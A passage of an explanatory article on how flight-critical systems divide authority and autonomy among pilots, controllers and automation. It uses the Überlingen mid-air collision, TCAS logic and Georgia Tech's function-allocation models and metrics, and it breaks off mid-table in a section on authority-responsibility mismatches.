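# Assessing how flight-critical systems divide authority and autonomy between humans and automation

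## What is being assigned, and what an assessment has to show

Several parties control an airliner at once. Its pilots steer it, mostly by setting an autopilot and a flight management computer. A controller on the ground assigns its height and route by radio, and devices in the cockpit and the control centre monitor for hazards and issue warnings or instructions. Designers decide in advance which party does what, but the division shifts during a flight, for example when a pilot switches off the autopilot, one control centre hands the aircraft to the next, or a collision alarm conflicts with an earlier clearance. Assessing this division means finding out, before anyone builds or approves the system, whether any task has been left unassigned, whether two parties can issue contrary orders, and what happens when one of them is overloaded, misinformed or absent.

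### The terms

A flight-critical system is one, on board or on the ground, whose failure or misuse can endanger an aircraft. An autopilot qualifies, and so do a control centre's radar and telephones. An agent is any person or automated system that can act in the operation. The definitions of authority and autonomy used here come from a NASA research announcement of August 2011. Clancey, Linde and colleagues (2013), in *Work Practice Simulation of Complex Human-Automation Systems in Safety Critical Situations*, adopted them provisionally for a study of a mid-air collision:

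- Authority is the right or power to operate controls, or to issue air traffic commands, that change an aircraft's position, velocity or attitude (its tilt in pitch and roll).
- Autonomy is the ability of a function or system to operate without intervention by a pilot or controller.

Authority and autonomy vary independently. An autopilot holding a set altitude has a good deal of autonomy, but only as much authority as the pilot gives it. A cockpit collision alarm runs without human input but cannot move a control surface.

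Delegation means lending authority for a time, with the possibility of taking it back. Pilots delegate when they let an automatic landing system fly the approach, but they keep the duty to watch the system and to reclaim control if it fails. That duty is a matter of responsibility, which means having to answer for the outcome of a task whoever carries it out. Clancey and colleagues take the distinction from a 2011 dissertation by So Young Kim at Georgia Tech, which ties authority to the resources to perform a function and responsibility to organisational and legal accountability. A machine can have authority, but responsibility stays with people even when the machine does the work, because nobody can discipline or sue a machine. Function allocation is the design decision that assigns each piece of work to an agent.

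NASA's phrase "right, or power" covers two things that an agent can have separately. A pilot in controlled airspace is able to climb at any moment but has no right to do so without a clearance. A controller has the right to order the climb but cannot make the aircraft climb. Clancey and colleagues therefore split authority into the authority to act and the authority to command. An agent under pressure may have to decide at the same time whether it is allowed to act and whether another agent is allowed to tell it to.

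### What NASA set out to check

The United States was then preparing NextGen, which would rebuild its air traffic system around satellite navigation and shared data, and planners expected traffic to double or triple by 2025. Brat (2010), in *Verification and Validation of Flight-Critical Systems*, described a new NASA effort that grew out of talks with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, and with the office planning NextGen. Verification means checking that a design meets its requirements, and validation means checking that the design, or a model of it, matches what happens in the world. Brat (2011), in *An Overview of the V&V of Flight-Critical Systems Effort at NASA*, was concerned that existing techniques for both would not cope with the changes ahead. "Authority and autonomy" was one of the effort's four themes. The others were safety arguments, distributed systems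 and software-intensive systems.

The division of authority and autonomy became a separate theme because NextGen would make roles less fixed. Pilots, controllers and automated systems might all define a flight path, and might negotiate over it. Proposals for who should prevail ranged from the existing model, in which the pilot always has final authority, to a more controversial one in which automation can take over.

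The 2011 project plan, which Clancey and colleagues excerpt and adapt, set a goal that still serves as a checklist. Assignments of authority and autonomy should be comprehensive, free of conflicts and ambiguities, and consistent with the safety objectives of the whole system, including resilience. Assignments are comprehensive if every necessary task, in every foreseen situation, has an agent that is both able and entitled to do it, since an agent can be one without the other. An authority conflict arises when two agents with authority over the same thing command incompatible actions. Even a design without contradictions can be ambiguous if the people in it can't tell who has authority at a given moment. Resilience is the ability to keep working safely through disturbances, including several that compound one another.

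The plan also named conditions under which these properties must hold. Some agents will have degraded capability, able to do only part of what the design assumes because of failure, overload, lost information or incapacitation. Authority takes time to pass from one agent to another, and this transition can cause both momentary and lasting problems. People and machines also delegate to each other during operation, so the assignment at a given moment may be one that no designer specified.

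Assessment is harder because, as the plan acknowledges, designers assign the roles but the actors carry them out according to their own view of those roles. Daily operations also continually compensate for gaps in the design and for people who cannot do everything their role demands. The plan concluded that safety has to come partly from predictable execution of assigned roles and partly from checks and balances that hold when execution fails. An allocation table is therefore a prediction about behaviour. An analyst can find no unowned task or contradiction in the table while the people on shift follow a different arrangement. The accident that Clancey and colleagues chose to study shows how far practice can depart from the assigned roles, and it centres on one device.

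### How TCAS works

TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, warns pilots of nearby aircraft and tells them how to avoid a collision. (International documents call the standard ACAS.) It needs no ground equipment. The unit sends a radio query to the transponders of surrounding aircraft, which reply automatically with their altitude among other data. The delay between query and reply gives the range, a directional antenna gives the bearing, and successive replies give the closing speed. Ladkin (2004), in *Causal Analysis of the ACAS/TCAS Sociotechnical System*, sets out the basic calculation:

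τ = R / (−dR/dt)

Here R is the range between the aircraft and dR/dt is its rate of change, which is negative while they approach each other. τ is therefore roughly the number of seconds until they meet if neither changes course. Later versions modify the formula but keep the principle. Above 20,000 feet, the unit issues a traffic advisory when τ falls to about 48 seconds and a resolution advisory at about 35, provided the aircraft are also too close in height. Two aircraft in level flight that cross 1,000 feet apart vertically, as European upper airspace allows, trigger neither advisory.

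When a crew hears a traffic advisory, a spoken "traffic, traffic", they should look for the other aircraft and hold their course. A resolution advisory instructs them to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. For a climb or descent, they should begin within five seconds and settle at 1,500 feet per minute. If both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units coordinate by radio so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". The units can later strengthen the advisory to 2,500 feet per minute, weaken it or reverse it, but they never advise a turn.

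TCAS does not control the aircraft, and a crew that follows its advisory is safe only if the other crew, which it probably cannot see, also follows its own. In 2002, no automatic link in use sent advisories to controllers, who learned of one only when a pilot found time to report it by radio.

### The collision over Überlingen

On 1 July 2002 at 21:35:32 UTC, two aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard. One was a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev Tu-154M flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people aboard, and the other was a DHL Boeing 757 cargo aircraft flying from Bergamo to Brussels with two pilots. The times here come from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, the German bureau for aircraft accident investigation. Local time was two hours ahead, and secondary accounts sometimes give the local time, 23:35, as UTC.

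Both aircraft were at 36,000 feet on tracks that crossed at right angles, in German airspace that the Zurich control centre managed by agreement. Zurich had scheduled two controllers for the night shift. One went to rest at about 21:15, as was usual when traffic thinned out, and the other took over every control task in the centre's airspace. His assistant had no authority to control traffic. A delayed Airbus was approaching Friedrichshafen airport on a separate radio frequency, so the controller worked two adjacent screens and rolled his chair between them.

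Technicians were redrawing the centre's airspace sectors that night, and to do this they cut the controller's screens off from the main radar computer. His fallback picture no longer matched radar targets to flight plans automatically or showed the visual conflict alert, which normally appears two minutes before aircraft come too close. Nothing on the screen indicated the loss, and he did not know of it. An audible alert still worked, but nobody in the room noticed when it sounded at 21:35:00.

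At 21:23 technicians also took down the controller's direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres, with his consent, and the backup system had a fault. He tried seven times to reach Friedrichshafen about the Airbus. At 21:33:24 the conflict alert went off at the neighbouring centre in Karlsruhe, whose staff tried eleven times to ring Zurich. They could have broadcast a warning on the international emergency frequency, but the rules required them to coordinate first with the responsible controller, whom they could not reach. The main lines were working again by 21:34:37, but nobody told him.

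| UTC | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS issues a traffic advisory in both cockpits. The aircraft are 9.94 nautical miles apart. |
| 21:34:49 | The controller begins telling the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet and to hurry. |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's pilot is already pushing the nose down. |
| 21:34:58 | The Boeing's captain disconnects the autopilot and starts down. |
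| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev. |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS tells the Boeing to increase its descent. |
| 21:35:12 | The controller reports traffic at the Tupolev's two o'clock. The Boeing is at its ten o'clock. |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports a "TCAS descent". The controller does not hear it. |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to increase its climb. |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. |

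The recorded figures fit the formula. At the resolution advisory the aircraft were 7.11 nautical miles apart and closing at roughly 710 knots, which gives 36 seconds, and the collision came 36 seconds later. (BFU writes 35 in its findings; its own timestamps give 36.)

One of the five men in the Tupolev's cockpit, a copilot with no assigned duties on this flight, said, "It says climb." The instructor in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. Six seconds after the advisory, the pilot flying pulled back on the control column and the descent stopped steepening. Clancey and colleagues read this as a sign that the crew was still weighing the two instructions, and think the controller's second call, one second later, settled the matter in favor of descending. In the Boeing, the captain was alone at the controls because his copilot had left for the lavatory half a minute before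 the advisory. The captain followed his advisory correctly but took 23 seconds to report it, and by then other transmissions drowned out his message.

BFU named two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew kept descending against the advisory. It named thin night staffing and the poor integration of TCAS into aviation as a whole as underlying causes. Johnson (2004), in *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report*, an analysis for the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol, thought the bureau said too little about the risk assessment that should precede such maintenance. BFU found that nobody had carried one out.

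Ladkin also counts TCAS itself as a cause. Without its advisory, the Boeing would have stayed level and the Tupolev would have passed beneath it, by more than 600 feet on his figure or about 1,100 feet using BFU's altitude for the collision. The argument is sound, but it shows only that the advisory was a necessary condition for the collision, not that crews would be safer without TCAS in general. His second point is more damaging. TCAS could reverse an advisory that was not working, but its criteria for a reversal were never met, even though both aircraft descended together on a collision course for half a minute. Investigators found no malfunction, so the fault lay in the requirements. A revised version of TCAS followed, but Clancey and colleagues note that it took over a decade to formalise and deploy.

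### Authority on paper and authority in practice

A check of the paperwork for Zurich's night shift would have found someone assigned to every role. Two controllers were to share the radar work, and the senior one was to cover part of the supervisor's and system manager's duties after those two went home. In practice one controller did all of this work, and BFU found that management had known about the habit and tolerated it for years. There was spare capacity in the room because the centre had posted a manager to support him and kept a system manager on, but he did not know what either was there to do.

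On the Tupolev, the airline's documents named the pilot in the left seat as pilot in command, but the Russian aviation ministry's named the instructor in the right seat. BFU sided with the ministry, and the crew seem to have worked on that basis. This ambiguity did less harm than the copilot's lack of standing, since he spoke up twice for following the TCAS advisory and no one heeded him.

Clancey and colleagues draw on the sociologist Max Weber to explain why formal rank does not determine whom people obey. A controller has what Weber called rational-legal authority, which rests on rules, training and office. But people also respond to tone of voice. A Russian pilot interviewed for a television documentary argued that anyone would naturally obey an urgent human being over a flat mechanical instruction. One interview is weak evidence, and the controller also had the advantage of speaking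 first. Still, a table of who outranks whom would leave out the influence of tone.

According to this analysis, nobody that night took authority that belonged to someone else. Instead, people failed to use the authority they had. The supervisor gave only a general briefing on the maintenance, the technicians assumed that explaining its effects was someone else's job, and the controller never stepped back to judge the staffing inadequate. An assessment that looks only for conflicting commands will miss all three failures.

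The rules for the transition also failed to match what people could know. Under the international procedures of the day, once an aircraft left its clearance to follow a resolution advisory, the controller was no longer responsible for separating it from other aircraft affected by the manoeuvre. He had to stop redirecting it once its pilot reported the manoeuvre. When the Boeing left its clearance at about 21:34:58, the controller stopped being responsible for keeping it apart from the Tupolev, but he had no means of knowing this. When he repeated his order to the Tupolev five seconds later, no pilot had yet reported a manoeuvre to him.

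Clancey and colleagues give two answers to whether the controller and TCAS had conflicting authority. Early in their report, they call the accident a paradigmatic case of such a conflict. After examining the idea of authority more closely, they conclude that the question is moot, since both were sources of advice and the pilots alone controlled the aircraft; the crew had to decide which advice to trust. That may well describe how the decision felt in the cockpit, but it is of little use to a designer. Each source issued instructions that a crew was supposed to obey promptly, the instructions were incompatible, and nothing in the design prevented this. A pre-approval check has to flag that combination, whether TCAS is said to have authority or only to give advice.

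### The pilot's final authority

The default today is that the pilot in command decides. US operating rules make that pilot directly responsible for the operation of the aircraft and the final authority over it. Under 2011 FAA guidance cited by Clancey and colleagues, TCAS does not alter or diminish the pilot's basic authority and responsibility for safe flight.

Some aircraft already depart from the default in narrow ways. Airbus's fly-by-wire airliners, in their normal control mode, limit bank, load factor and angle of attack whatever the pilot does with the stick. On the F-16 fighter, an automatic system takes the controls and pulls up when it calculates that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, then returns control to the pilot. Garmin's Autoland, in service on light aircraft since 2020, chooses an airport and lands there after a passenger presses a button or the system detects that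 the pilot has stopped responding. Ordinary use of an autopilot or automatic landing system does not depart from the default, because the pilot can take the authority back.

Final authority fixes who decides and leaves open how. In 2002 the guidance on that was a muddle, as the documents collected by BFU show:

- The international rules of the air left the pilot responsible for whatever action would best avert a collision, and the matching operating procedures preserved the pilot's "best judgement and full authority".
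- A technical annex from the same international body warned that crews must avoid manoeuvring against an advisory.
- European guidance held that a pilot with contradictory instructions from a controller and from TCAS should follow TCAS.
- The Tupolev's flight manual ranked visual watch and obedience to air traffic control as the most important means of avoiding collisions, with TCAS as an additional aid. The operator's rules nonetheless banned manoeuvres contrary to an advisory.

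A conscientious crew could find support here for either course, at least until the advisory sounded.

BFU recommended requiring pilots to follow resolution advisories even when a controller instructs otherwise. Ladkin objected that this would be unprecedented in a field where the commander has always had the last word. He added that researchers had proved the TCAS logic correct for encounters between two aircraft, but that at least one arrangement of three remained unresolved. The three-aircraft problem has some bearing on Überlingen, because the false report of traffic at two o'clock may have led the Tupolev's commander to believe in a third aircraft that his display did not show. But that report came sixteen seconds after the descent began, so it can help explain why the crew kept descending but not why they started. BFU's proposal also kept an exemption for cases where compliance would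 be too dangerous, so it would have narrowed the commander's discretion without abolishing it. The case for narrowing it is strong when advisories are coordinated, because a crew that uses its own judgement also puts the other aircraft at risk.

### Why earlier tests left a gap

Before NASA's programme, analysts had two main ways of examining such a design. Studies of human-automation problems focused on one operator and one interface, such as a pilot with the cockpit displays or a controller with the traffic display. Reviews of whole operational concepts covered everyone but, as Clancey and colleagues put it, often used crude models of people and automation. Detailed simulations with real crews fell between the two, but they were expensive and slow, and covered only some scenarios, usually simplified ones.

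Clancey and colleagues argue that TCAS's certifiers treated it like equipment that flies the aircraft, when it actually gives instructions to a pilot who may be listening to someone else. A cockpit trial would have shown a trained crew responding well, as the Boeing's captain did in the Überlingen collision when he reached the required rate of descent within 12 seconds of disconnecting the autopilot. A review of Zurich's duty schedule would have shown two qualified controllers on shift. Neither exercise would have tested what happens when a lone controller orders a descent seven seconds before TCAS advises a climb. Later simulation of the accident confirmed that a few seconds either way changed the outcome.

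NASA's theme aimed at this middle ground, with models of several people and machines acting at once that were detailed enough to expose a bad assignment and could be used early enough in design to fix it cheaply. NASA also looked for methods outside the agency. Aerospace Manufacturing and Design (2013) reported a contract for Saab Sensis to build scenarios that would reveal problems in assigning authority to automated systems in current and planned operations.

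## Checking that every task has an owner able to do it

To check that every task has an owner, a designer needs a list of tasks that is separate from the list of who does them. Duty rosters and cockpit manuals list tasks under the people responsible for them, so they omit any task that nobody is responsible for. On the night of the Überlingen collision, nobody was responsible for telling the controller what had been switched off for maintenance.

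Once the work has its own list, the test for comprehensiveness takes one line:

for every foreseen situation s, and every task t that s requires, there is an agent a such that able(a, t, s) and entitled(a, t, s)

To be able to do a task, an agent needs the relevant skill, the information the task depends on, and enough time left over from its other tasks.

### From goals to a running model

Amy Pritchett, Karen Feigh, So Young Kim and colleagues at Georgia Tech developed Work Models that Compute, a way to write such lists and run them as simulations, and described it in *Modeling human-automation function allocation* (2014). Johnson gives a longer account in *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies Between Humans and Flight Deck*, the final report of a NASA-funded project that ran from 2006 to 2010. The report's example is an airliner descending to land.

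The modellers start with the two goals of the descent, which are to fly and land safely and to save fuel and time. The next level has three priorities (manoeuvring the aircraft, keeping to the flight rules, and working with the air traffic system), followed by a level of six broad functions, such as managing the trajectory, and a level of ten narrower ones, such as controlling airspeed. For any function, the level above gives its purpose and the level below describes how the aircraft achieves it. At this stage, the model does not include the pilot or the autopilot.

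At the lowest level of the model, the modellers break each narrow function into actions. An action is a piece of work that one agent does at one time, such as lowering the flaps or checking the altitude. For each action, they record which items of information, called resources, it reads and which it changes. Controlling airspeed, for example, reads and changes the current airspeed. Together, resources such as airspeed, altitude, the last clearance and the setting of a dial make up the state of the world in the model.

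The allocation table comes next. The modellers give each action an agent to carry it out, and note separately which agent answers for the result. They also give it a duration, a priority and a rule for when it next falls due. The rule can depend on the state of the flight. A pilot who is planning ahead checks progress towards a waypoint, a named point on the route, after an interval of

distance to the waypoint / maximum airspeed

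If the maximum speed is 300 knots, the next check comes in two minutes when 10 nautical miles remain and in 12 seconds when one remains.

The simulation program then sorts all the actions by due time and passes the first one to the agent assigned to it. The agent carries it out, the resources change, the action gets a new due time, and the program sorts the list again. The simplest agent performs every action perfectly as soon as it falls due. This suits automation, and it also shows whether a procedure would work if people followed it exactly. A more human agent can handle only a limited number of actions at once. When a new action would exceed the limit, the agent delays or interrupts the actions with the lowest priority and returns to them later. It never forgets an action it has put off, whereas real pilots sometimes do when something interrupts a checklist.

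### The work that comes from dividing the work

The Georgia Tech group distinguишes taskwork, which the flight itself requires, from teamwork, which is needed only because several agents share the flight. If a pilot controls airspeed directly, the model has one action and one resource. If the automation controls it, the pilot has to enter a target speed, so the model also has a second action, updating the target, and a second resource, the target itself. Both additions are teamwork because flying the aircraft doesn't itself require them.

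Waypoints are a clearer case. In the most manual of the four descent designs that the group compared, the pilot has two actions: managing progress from one waypoint to the next, and redirecting the aircraft to a different waypoint when a controller asks. In the most automated design, the automation does both, and the pilot instead has four other actions: changing the route pages on the flight computer, monitoring progress, confirming which waypoint is active, and monitoring the distance to it. Over the whole descent, the automation's list of actions grows from 9 to 17, while the pilot's shrinks from 34 to 26.

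Pritchett points out in *Modelling the Work of the Flightdeck* that adding members to a team increases the total work, even when each member has less to do. An allocation table that lists only taskwork, and not coordination, understates the load on the people in it. It can also hide gaps, because coordination tasks can lack an owner just as flying tasks can.

### Five requirements and eight measures

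In *Requirements for effective function allocation* (2014), Feigh and Pritchett set out what any allocation has to satisfy:

1. Each agent can perform each function it receives, taken singly.
2. Each agent can perform its whole set of functions together, under realistic conditions.
3. The team can carry out the allocation with a reasonable amount of teamwork.
4. The allocation fits the dynamics of the work, so that agents do not keep waiting for, interrupting or counteracting each other.
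5. Designers choose the allocation deliberately, and early enough that technology and interfaces have not already settled it.

A table is enough to check whether an agent can do each of its tasks individually. Checking whether it can do them all together usually takes a simulation, because the answer depends on when the tasks fall due. For instance, a late change of route requires a crew to answer an instruction and reprogram a computer at the same moment. Tasks that look separate on paper can also interact through the aircraft's dynamics. If the pilot controls pitch with the column while the automation sets the thrust, each one's corrections disturb the other's task, because pitch and speed affect each other.

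To measure how far an allocation falls short, the group use eight metrics, which they published in *Measuring human-automation function allocation* (2014). Johnson gives the counting rules for the descent:

| Issue | What the analyst counts |
|---|---|
| Workload | The pilot's actions, their combined duration, and the times when demand exceeds the pilot's limit |
| Coherence | The share of functions that belong wholly to one agent |
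| Responsibility without authority | Functions that one agent performs and another answers for |
| Interruption | Alerts that arrive while the pilot is doing a briefing or checklist |
| Boundary conditions | Time during which the automation is outside the limits within which it works properly |
| Human adaptation | No count: a judgement on whether the design suits the way a hurried or a methodical pilot works |
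| Stability | The share of the pilot's actions that the pilot could not predict, or could not time |
| Mission performance | Thrust used, time to land, and air traffic restrictions missed |

For workload, let n(t) be the number of actions demanded of the pilot at time t, and m the most that the pilot can handle. A spike is an occasion when n(t) exceeds m. Saturation is

∫ n(t) dt, taken over the periods when n(t) > m

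so the size and the length of an overload both count. Every action has a weight of one, because the group had no data on how demanding each action was. Johnson therefore calls the result taskload and treats it as a predictor of workload.

Coherence is a percentage:

100 × (functions assigned wholly to one agent) / (all functions in the hierarchy)

A second score measures how many levels up the hierarchy an analyst can go and still find functions that belong to a single agent. A low score suggests that an agent's duties are too scattered to form a recognisable role.

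The interruption count covers three alerts: a reminder to reset the target altitude, a tone when the aircraft is within 1,000 feet of that altitude, and a request for more drag when the aircraft is 10 knots too fast. For boundary conditions, the analyst separately times how long the aircraft is more than 10 knots above or 15 knots below the commanded speed, how long it is more than 400 feet from the planned height, and how long meeting the next restriction would take a faster descent than the aircraft or its computer allows. These are rough indicators. The speed measure also includes time spent slowing towards a newly entered target, so even an undisturbed flight scores above zero.

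### Four ways to fly the same descent

Kim (2011) developed the metrics in a doctoral dissertation, *Model-based metrics of human-automation function allocation in complex work environments*, and tested them on a simulated Boeing 747-400 descending from 31,000 feet to runway 25L at Los Angeles. The figures below are from Johnson's account of the study.

An airliner's flight management system works out a route and a descent path. The autoflight system, which combines autopilot and autothrottle, steers towards targets for heading, height and speed. Kim compared four ways of connecting these systems to a pilot:

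- Highly automated: controllers' instructions go by data link straight into the flight management system, which sets every target. The pilot handles flaps, landing gear, speed brakes and checklists, and monitors the rest. No airline then flew this way.
- Mostly automated: the same, except that the pilot receives the instructions and programs them in.
- Mixed: the flight management system sets the heading, and the pilot works out height and speed targets and dials them in.
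- Mostly manual: the pilot dials in every target.

Even in the mostly manual design, the autopilot moves the control surfaces, so none of the four tests hand flying.

The group simulated each design in ten versions of the descent. One was undisturbed, and in three the controller cleared the aircraft to descend between about 130 and 200 seconds after it had passed the best point to start. Another three had an unexpected change of route, and the last three had a tailwind of 30, 50 or 80 knots. The simulated pilots had one of three styles from the psychologist Erik Hollnagel. An opportunistic pilot reacts to whatever is most pressing, a tactical one follows a routine scan, and a strategic one looks ahead. Each could handle up to three, seven or 50 actions at once (50 was in effect no limit). Combining the versions, styles and limits gave 90 flights for each design and 360 in all.

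| Design | Pilot actions per flight (no limit) | Coherence | Interruptions per flight | Seconds more than 400 feet off the planned height (late descent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly automated | 543 | 67% | 0.18 | 621 |
| Mostly automated | 544 | 71% | 0.22 | 650 |
| Mixed | 902 | 67% | 0.99 | 435 |
| Mostly manual | 773 | 76% | 1.03 | 435 |

The mixed design gave the pilot the most to do, because the pilot had to set dials as in the manual design and also do much of the monitoring required by the automated ones. The pilot's actions totaled 2,396 seconds in a descent that takes about 1,660, so on average the pilot was performing more than one action at a time. Automating half of a task whose parts are closely linked may therefore leave the pilot busier than before.

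Johnson also concludes that automation changed the nature of the work without reducing the total, since the highly automated and mostly manual designs did not differ significantly. The evidence that the total did not fall is weak. The pilot in the highly automated design had 30 per cent fewer actions, and much of the variation that kept this difference from being significant came from the three pilot styles, which the modellers had built in themselves. They also ran each combination only once, so the test result depended on how many variants they chose to include.

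The change in the kind of work is clearer. In the two automated designs, most of the pilot's actions were monitoring. When the simulated pilots were limited to three actions at once, they dropped monitoring first, and the automated designs lost the most of it. The modellers partly built in this result by giving monitoring a low priority, but that priority is realistic. A static table of task owners can therefore assign monitoring to someone even though nobody may be doing it in the busiest minutes of the descent.

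The coherence scores deserve less weight. The best and worst designs differ by two functions out of 21. Scoring also takes judgement. The pilot monitors the heading in all four designs and also sets it in the mostly manual one, yet the modellers count heading control as wholly the automation's. Johnson accepts that the absolute values depend on how the modeller draws the hierarchy, and uses them only for comparison. The manual designs had about five times as many interruptions, despite automation's reputation for interrupting at bad moments, apparently because speed drifted further and triggered the request for drag.

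No design was best in every scenario. After a late clearance, the automated designs missed more of the height restrictions along the route because the flight management system limited the descent to a preset rate. The pilot could have raised this limit, but the modellers assumed that the pilot would not notice it. In the tailwind, the manual designs did worse because a tactical pilot checked the path once a minute, while the flight management system corrected it constantly. Since the late-clearance result depends on the modellers' assumption, it does not measure how often real pilots would miss the limit. It does identify a task, raising the limit, that the pilot in the model had the authority to do but did not know was needed.

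### A worked example

An analyst can find the same kind of gap without running a simulation. In a hypothetical design, clearances go by data link straight into the autoflight system, which here includes the flight management system. The system has a maximum descent rate that no display shows. In the table, "can" means that an agent has the means and information to do a task, and "may" means that the rules entitle it to act.

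| Task | Pilot | Autoflight system | Controller | Assigned to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the aircraft to a lower height | – | – | can, may | Controller |
| Set the cleared height as the target | can, may | can, may | – | Autoflight system |
| Follow the descent path | can, may | can, may | – | Autoflight system |
| Extend the speed brakes when the system requests drag | can, may | – | – | Pilot |
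| Judge whether a late clearance still lets the aircraft meet the next height restriction | may | can | may | Controller |
| Warn the controller that the aircraft will miss the restriction | may | can | – | Nobody |

The assigned agent has both marks for each of the first four tasks. The controller is entitled to judge a late clearance, but the answer depends on how fast this aircraft will descend, and the controller cannot see the limit on its descent rate. Checking only that each task has someone assigned to it would miss this problem.

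Warning the controller is an orphan task. The autoflight system can calculate that the aircraft will miss the restriction but is not authorized to initiate a message. The pilot may call the controller at any time but doesn't know that the aircraft will miss it. If a clearance comes late, the aircraft can miss its restriction even if everyone performs every assigned duty they can.

Showing the predicted miss to the pilot would put "can, may" in the pilot's column for both tasks, and the designer could then assign them there. The display would also create a new task, watching it, which needs its own row and some of the pilot's time during a busy part of the flight. (Setting the target and following the path each have two agents with both marks. That is no gap, but it does leave room for conflicting commands.)

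Missing information is harder to spot by eye in a full-sized design. *Work Representations for Evaluating and Modeling Human-Machine Systems* (Billman, 2014) proposes comparing two matrices. In the work matrix, each row is a function, such as accepting an instruction from air traffic control, and each column is a variable that some function needs or changes. The device matrix has the same columns, but its rows are displays and controls. A variable that the work needs but the device lacks is a failure of coverage, while a variable in the device that serves no function is overhead.

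Billman compares the work with the device as a whole, which can miss a task whose owner is unable to do it. If the descent limit appeared only on the pilot's display, the design would pass even though the controller, who has to make the judgement, still couldn't see it. The analyst needs a separate device matrix for each agent and should compare each matrix only with the functions that agent owns.

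### Why capability lists and automation scales miss the gaps

Designers have long had quicker tools, the best known of which is the Fitts list, from a 1951 report on air navigation and traffic control edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts. In the list, people are better at improvising, exercising judgement and recognising patterns, and machines are better at reacting quickly, repeating routine tasks and doing many things at once. The designer assigns each task to whichever is better at that kind of task.

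For the orphan task in the example, the list would probably favour the pilot, since deciding when to warn a controller takes judgement. But the list rates people and machines in general and ignores what a particular cockpit displays, so it would not show that this pilot has no prediction to act on. It also works only on tasks the designer has already thought of, and many coordination tasks don't exist until the designer has divided the work. Johnson adds that, in practice, engineers read the list as a challenge to automate whatever they can, leaving people with the remaining tasks, scattered across the operation.

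The other common tool is a scale of automation levels. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the standard ten-level version in 1978. At the bottom, the human does the whole job and the computer only implements it. In the middle, the computer suggests an action or carries one out with approval. At the top, the computer decides whether to do the job and whether to tell the human anything. The scale describes a single decision well enough, but a descent involves dozens. In Kim's highly automated design, the speed brakes are entirely manual and the heading is almost entirely automatic, so one number for the whole design would describe neither. The scale also has no level for a task that nobody owns.

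The scale can mislead even about a single decision. TCAS only advises, so it would sit around level four, where the computer selects an action and the human may or may not carry it out. A designer who knew only the level would expect the pilot to deliberate, but the pilot must start responding within five seconds, which leaves no time for that. Later researchers, including Sheridan, rated information gathering, analysis, decision and action separately. Johnson objects that they still judged the results by general rules of thumb and did not analyse particular work in its context.

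The Fitts list is a reasonable first check for tasks an agent plainly cannot do, and the scale helps designers explain to each other how a function works. But neither tool starts from a list of the work, so designers cannot use them to find what is missing from it.

### When the list itself is incomplete

The check is limited because no task list for an operation this complex is ever complete. In Kim's study, which supports this point, late clearances, changes of route and tailwinds did not, overall, raise the simulated pilots' taskload, though one would expect them to keep a real crew busier. Johnson explains that the flights with a changed route passed fewer waypoints, and that the modellers had not described every way a pilot might respond to the disturbances. Such omissions make a design look better than it is, because the check counts neither the time a missing task takes nor its need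 for an owner. The check can therefore show that an allocation has gaps, but passing it does not prove that there are none.

One of several precautions against this risk is to derive the tasks from the goals of the operation before consulting existing procedures. Procedures cover routine work, while Billman is concerned with situations in which crews have to combine partial solutions in new ways. A description of functions is more likely to cover what crews need in those situations, but it may still leave gaps. Billman's cockpit matrix covers only a routine domestic flight, and Billman presents it as a necessary but not sufficient description of the work.

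The analyst can use the information in the model to check for missing tasks. If an action reads a resource that neither another action nor the physical world supplies, the analyst has probably left out a task. Billman would class an unused variable as overhead, but it is worth checking too, because someone may have put it on the display for a task the analyst forgot.

Running the model through disturbed flights helps too, because the analyst can trace each missed restriction to an action that came too late or that no agent performed. Johnson also recommends comparing the results with what real crews do in simulators and in service, because they will do things the modellers never wrote down.

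Who draws up the list also matters. *Function allocation in complex systems* argues that allocation should concern everyone who commissions, sponsors, designs, implements or uses a system. At Zurich, a list written by controllers alone could easily have left out the briefing on what the maintenance would disable, which a technician would have been more likely to think of.

Some tasks will still be missing, so a design also needs a rule for who takes on unforeseen tasks. In an aircraft, the pilot in command is responsible for them, with final authority over whatever the procedures leave out. But the pilot can take on an unforeseen task only after noticing that it needs doing, and in the worked example the pilot would not have noticed.

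## When one agent acts and another must answer for it

Giving a task to a capable agent can still create work for someone else. Suppose a controller lets crews choose their own speed to stay a set time behind the aircraft in front, but remains answerable for the spacing. The controller must then check whether the crews are keeping the spacing properly and step in if they are not. Engineers call it an authority-responsibility mismatch when one agent has the authority to carry out a task and another is responsible for the result. David Woods, a researcher on human-machine systems, identified the problem in 1985.

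Many mismatches are deliberate, because they put a check on the acting agent. Bhattacharyya (2016), in *Analysis and Synthesis of Allocations of Authority and Responsibility*, a Georgia Tech thesis that Pritchett supervised, treats them as a form of redundancy and describes the extra work they create. Nobody knows in advance when the acting agent will fail, so the responsible agent has to keep watching. To do this, the responsible agent needs the same or equivalent information, which someone has to supply. If something goes wrong, the responsible agent must decide whether to intervene, often with little time.

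### Twenty-five ways to divide an arrival

In *Computational Simulation of Authority-Responsibility Mismatches in Air-Ground Function Allocation*, Ijtsma, Pritchett and Bhattacharyya (2015) set out to measure the extra work. They used Work Models that Compute, in which an analyst can reassign an action without rewriting it. Bhattacharyya's thesis describes the experiment in more detail.

Three simulated aircraft approach runway 18R at Schiphol airport in Amsterdam. One comes from the west, and two come from the east, one behind the other. An aircraft with no other ahead of it flies a continuous, fuel-saving descent, while one following another adjusts its speed to keep its interval. Normally the western aircraft joins the line between the other two. In a second version it asks to land first, as a medical flight might, and the eastern pair have to fly a longer path to land behind it.

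The study treats each of the three crews and the one controller as a single agent that includes its automation. It therefore examines mismatches between air and ground and doesn't separate a pilot from an autopilot, although the same reasoning applies to them.

The modellers sorted the actions into eight blocks. In their vocabulary, "management" mostly means choosing a target and "control" means carrying it out. They then defined five allocations that move the blocks in steps from the controller to the crews:

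| Block | Typical action | Passes to the crews at allocation |
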